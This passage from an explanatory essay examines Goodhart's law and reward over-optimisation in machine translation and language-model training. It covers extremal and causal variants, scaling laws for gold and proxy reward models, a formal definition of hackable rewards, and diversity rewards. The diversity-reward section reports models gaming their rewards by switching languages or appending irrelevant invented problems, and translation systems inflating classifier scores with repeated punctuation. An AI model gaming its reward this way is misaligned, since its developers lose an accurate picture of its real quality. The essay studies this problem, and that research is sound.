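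Even when r is zero, reranking can reduce accuracy, because the candidate that beam search ranks first is usually better than the average candidate. This seems to explain the Dutch reranking result better than Goodhart's law does, since most of the loss came from top-k sampling.

### Scores outside their usual range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a range where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Readings taken in ordinary winds would not reveal the fault.

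Training without an anchor probably explains the loss of accuracy in the Dutch experiments. The classifiers had learned from books and the base model's output, but the unanchored systems could produce text unlike either. These systems' classifier scores rose sharply while their accuracy fell.

The diagnosis is uncertain, partly because Dutch readers have not judged those sentences. Lai and colleagues also didn't report an unanchored system trained on COMET alone, so some of the loss may come from unanchored training itself, whatever the reward.

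The clearest extremal cases involve two quality scores, BLEURT with its hotel reviews and the subtitle scoring model that became unreliable as training went on.

The damage from such errors depends on how large the rare ones are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that long tails, where huge errors are rare but not negligible, make harm more likely. A near-perfect score for a hotel review is one of these rare, huge errors. An optimiser that searches widely enough will find it even if ordinary tests miss it.

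### Rare words without apt word choice

In the causal variant, somebody raises the measure without touching what normally causes it. One example from Manheim and Garrabrant is a teacher who changes students' grades to higher ones without teaching them anything. Similarly, apt word choice normally produces lexical diversity, but a system can also produce it by inserting rare words that don't fit.

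This variant describes the weakness of diversity scores well. It doesn't require extreme values, because a few wrong words are enough. The best real example comes from Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör's early experiments, where extra length raised the diversity reward while the translations got worse. "Community bicycles" is a weaker example, because nobody had rewarded the tagged system for variety.

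The adversarial variant fits this case poorly because it requires an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever sets the measure. In the story of the cobra bounty, colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people farmed cobras to collect the money. A translation system has no plan to deceive its developers, and none of the developers set out to cheat. Gao and colleagues likewise doubted that the models in their experiments were capable of adversarial strategies. Reward training does resemble the bounty, however, in that it changes behaviour in ways the designers did not foresee.

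The categories also overlap. The rows of full stops in Dutch could count as causal, because adding dots doesn't make a sentence original, or as extremal, because ordinary books rarely contain so many. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" may not be what Goodhart meant. The distinction still has some practical value, because an anchor can keep a system away from strange text but protects less well when a few ordinary but wrong words can raise the score.

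### Measuring over-optimisation

To see whether a proxy has been optimised too far, researchers need to know the true quality at many levels of optimisation. Human ratings are too expensive for this, so Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, as the true quality. They used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion adjustable values, to label which answer was better in pairs of answers to written instructions. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion values, on these comparisons, using 90,000 for each proxy in the main experiments.

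The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, a form of reranking in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, along these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original model, a measure of how far the answers have moved. A larger α makes the score rise faster, and a larger β makes it decline earlier and more steeply. The formulas imply that the best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

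For best-of-n, d depends only on the number of answers. It is about 1.2 for 10 answers, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000, so picking one of ten Dutch translations applies comparatively mild optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers and then tested its prediction at 60,000, which makes the formula more credible than a curve fitted afterwards.

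The simple noise described above cannot produce a decline, so Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance. It acted like stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. If it also works that way in translation, the English-to-Turkish systems had probably not yet passed their peak CometKiwi score, which would help explain why stronger penalties lowered it.

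*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supports the general picture and adds the effect of data. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of the paper's theory, this 500-fold increase in data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

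Both studies measure how well a proxy imitates another model, but not how far that model is from what people want. Aouad and colleagues also did not test their formula on a system trained on the reward. The results concern proxies that learn from judgments of overall quality. A naturalness classifier isn't trained on such judgments, so there is no reason to expect a translation's overall quality to follow the same curve.

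### Which proxies can a system hack?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test that needs no curve. Two reward functions are hackable if some pair of systems, A and B, satisfies both of these conditions:

J₁(A) < J₁(B) and J₂(A) > J₂(B)

A proxy is hackable if moving from system A to system B can raise the average reward under the proxy (J₁) while lowering it under the true goal (J₂). In one example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is safe, because it never reverses the true order of two outcomes. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

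Safe proxies are much rarer once systems can behave randomly. Suppose three translation systems have true qualities of 0, 4 and 10, and a proxy gives them 0, 6 and 10. The proxy ranks all three correctly. Then suppose a coin toss decides, for each sentence, whether the worst or the best system translates it. This mixture averages 5 in both true quality and proxy score. It is better than the middle system, which has a true quality of 4, but the proxy ranks it lower because it gives the middle system a 6.

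Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a developer can vary a system's probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all possible systems exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every system. With a finite list of systems, a less trivial unhackable proxy always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof had overlooked, but it excludes only an unusual case.)

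By this definition, practically every automatic translation score is hackable, including COMET. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. The theorem is a good reason not to optimise a naturalness classifier without limit, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular system lost meaning that way.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a definition of reward hacking with two conditions. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward on the original system's behaviour, and the optimised system must do worse than the original on the true reward. The hotel-review system meets both conditions. The unanchored Dutch systems are harder to classify. If the true reward is accuracy, they did worse than the base model, but nobody has checked whether the classifiers' scores were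 correlated with accuracy in the base model's output. If the true reward is what readers prefer overall, we don't know whether they did worse.

### Diversity rewards for language models

Work on chatbots and mathematics is a closer parallel, because developers in those fields do reward diversity directly. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiplied a quality reward by one of two diversity rewards. The first was the share of four-word sequences in an answer that appeared in no other answer to the same prompt. The second used a classifier to detect whether answers differed in meaning.

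| Reward | General win rate | Creative-writing win rate | Number of different answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 | 23.4% |
| Quality × different word sequences | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 | 22.5% |
| Quality × different meanings | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 | 26.9% |

GPT-4o judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Maths accuracy is for a single attempt, with a different model. For writing, the researchers trained the table's quality-only system with the same version of the algorithm as the other two systems. Their main comparison used a weaker quality-only system, with a general win rate of 48.7%, which makes diversity look more beneficial than it was.

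Rewarding different word sequences did no visible harm in writing tasks. In maths, accuracy fell slightly, and the researchers found that the model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Rewarding different meanings raised accuracy, which is good evidence that diversity rewards need not reduce quality. Translation can't simply adopt this approach, though. Unlike good solutions to a maths problem, which may take different routes, good translations of a sentence should all mean the same thing, so a reward for different meanings would encourage mistranslation.

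A diversity measure based on meaning can be gamed in maths too. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) combined such a measure with a reward for the correct final answer. Their model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, such as a problem about powers of five. When they discounted diversity in answers barely related to the question, the model added material that was only superficially related. After a question about Bobby's lunch breaks, it invented one about Bobby's dog. The problem disappeared when a reward model judged the whole response.

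In another experiment, which used general instructions, Chen and colleagues weakened a setting that restrains the diversity reward. The share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.83 and then 0.96, while the quality score rose from 6.56 to 6.72 and then fell to 3.44. Because the training maximised the quality score as well as diversity, the fall may simply mean that diversity had come to outweigh quality, although it looks like over-optimisation.

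Other developers reward diversity only when an answer is good enough. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding diversity in all answers, or only in wrong ones, severely reduced test performance and made responses much longer. Rewarding it only in correct answers limited the problem. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) similarly uses a quality threshold, and separately penalises answers that are too long or in the wrong language. Lai and colleagues' minimum COMET score follows the same principle, but COMET only estimates whether a translation is right, while a program can check a maths answer exactly.

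### Is "over-optimisation" the right name?

Gao and colleagues use "overoptimisation" to mean optimising a learned proxy so far that the true objective suffers. Aouad and colleagues define it as the range in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. Both definitions require that someone is optimising a score and that true quality falls as the optimisation continues.

Tagging doesn't meet the first condition, because its developers don't optimise a score for diversity or naturalness, so its losses are more accurately called a side effect. Adding more original text resembles increasing the optimisation pressure, and the Dutch accuracy scores fell with each addition, but two amounts and no human ratings are too little evidence to establish a trend. Some of the errors are imitation. Lai and colleagues note that the old spelling *algemeene* appears in their original Dutch books, so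 the tagged system had learned it from its examples.

Reward training optimises a score, but the anchored Dutch systems don't show the decline expected from over-optimisation. On the validation books, COMET slipped slightly for some systems early in training, but most scores were roughly stable after 2,000 steps. Removing the anchor lowered accuracy in every case. This is consistent with over-optimisation, but also with the loss of the human translations that had taught the system to be accurate. With only two anchor settings, we can't tell these explanations apart.

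The English-to-Turkish experiment has more settings, but it doesn't show a clear peak either. As the weight on the diversity reward increased, the type-token ratio rose and then fell only slightly, while CometKiwi fell from the start.

The term "over-optimisation" fits best where developers optimised a score for overall quality. In He and colleagues' worst case, COMET-QE rose while BLEURT collapsed, and in the subtitle experiment GPT-4o's ratings rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing. But neither system was being trained to sound more natural or use a wider vocabulary.

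On the opposing view, most of the losses in this literature are ordinary trade-offs. Some loss may be unavoidable, and a developer who accepts a little inaccuracy for much better style has not necessarily made a mistake. Tagging was a roughly even exchange in German and a bad one in English by the MQM weights in Freitag and colleagues' evaluation, which cover both accuracy and style. A publisher of light fiction might weigh the errors differently and prefer the tagged English, but the hotel reviews would be an unacceptable trade under any weights.

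Top-k sampling, old spellings, repeated punctuation and a tag that also marked machine-made English may explain many of the Dutch problems, and a developer could fix these flaws in the data and set-up without giving up on naturalness. Over-optimisation could still have contributed, because an optimiser can turn a minor flaw in the data into a regular feature of the translations, as it did with the repeated punctuation.

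A simpler explanation is enough for tagging and reranking. With tagging, the developers changed which texts the system imitated, and with reranking, they changed how it chose among candidate translations. Neither change included a check against the source text.
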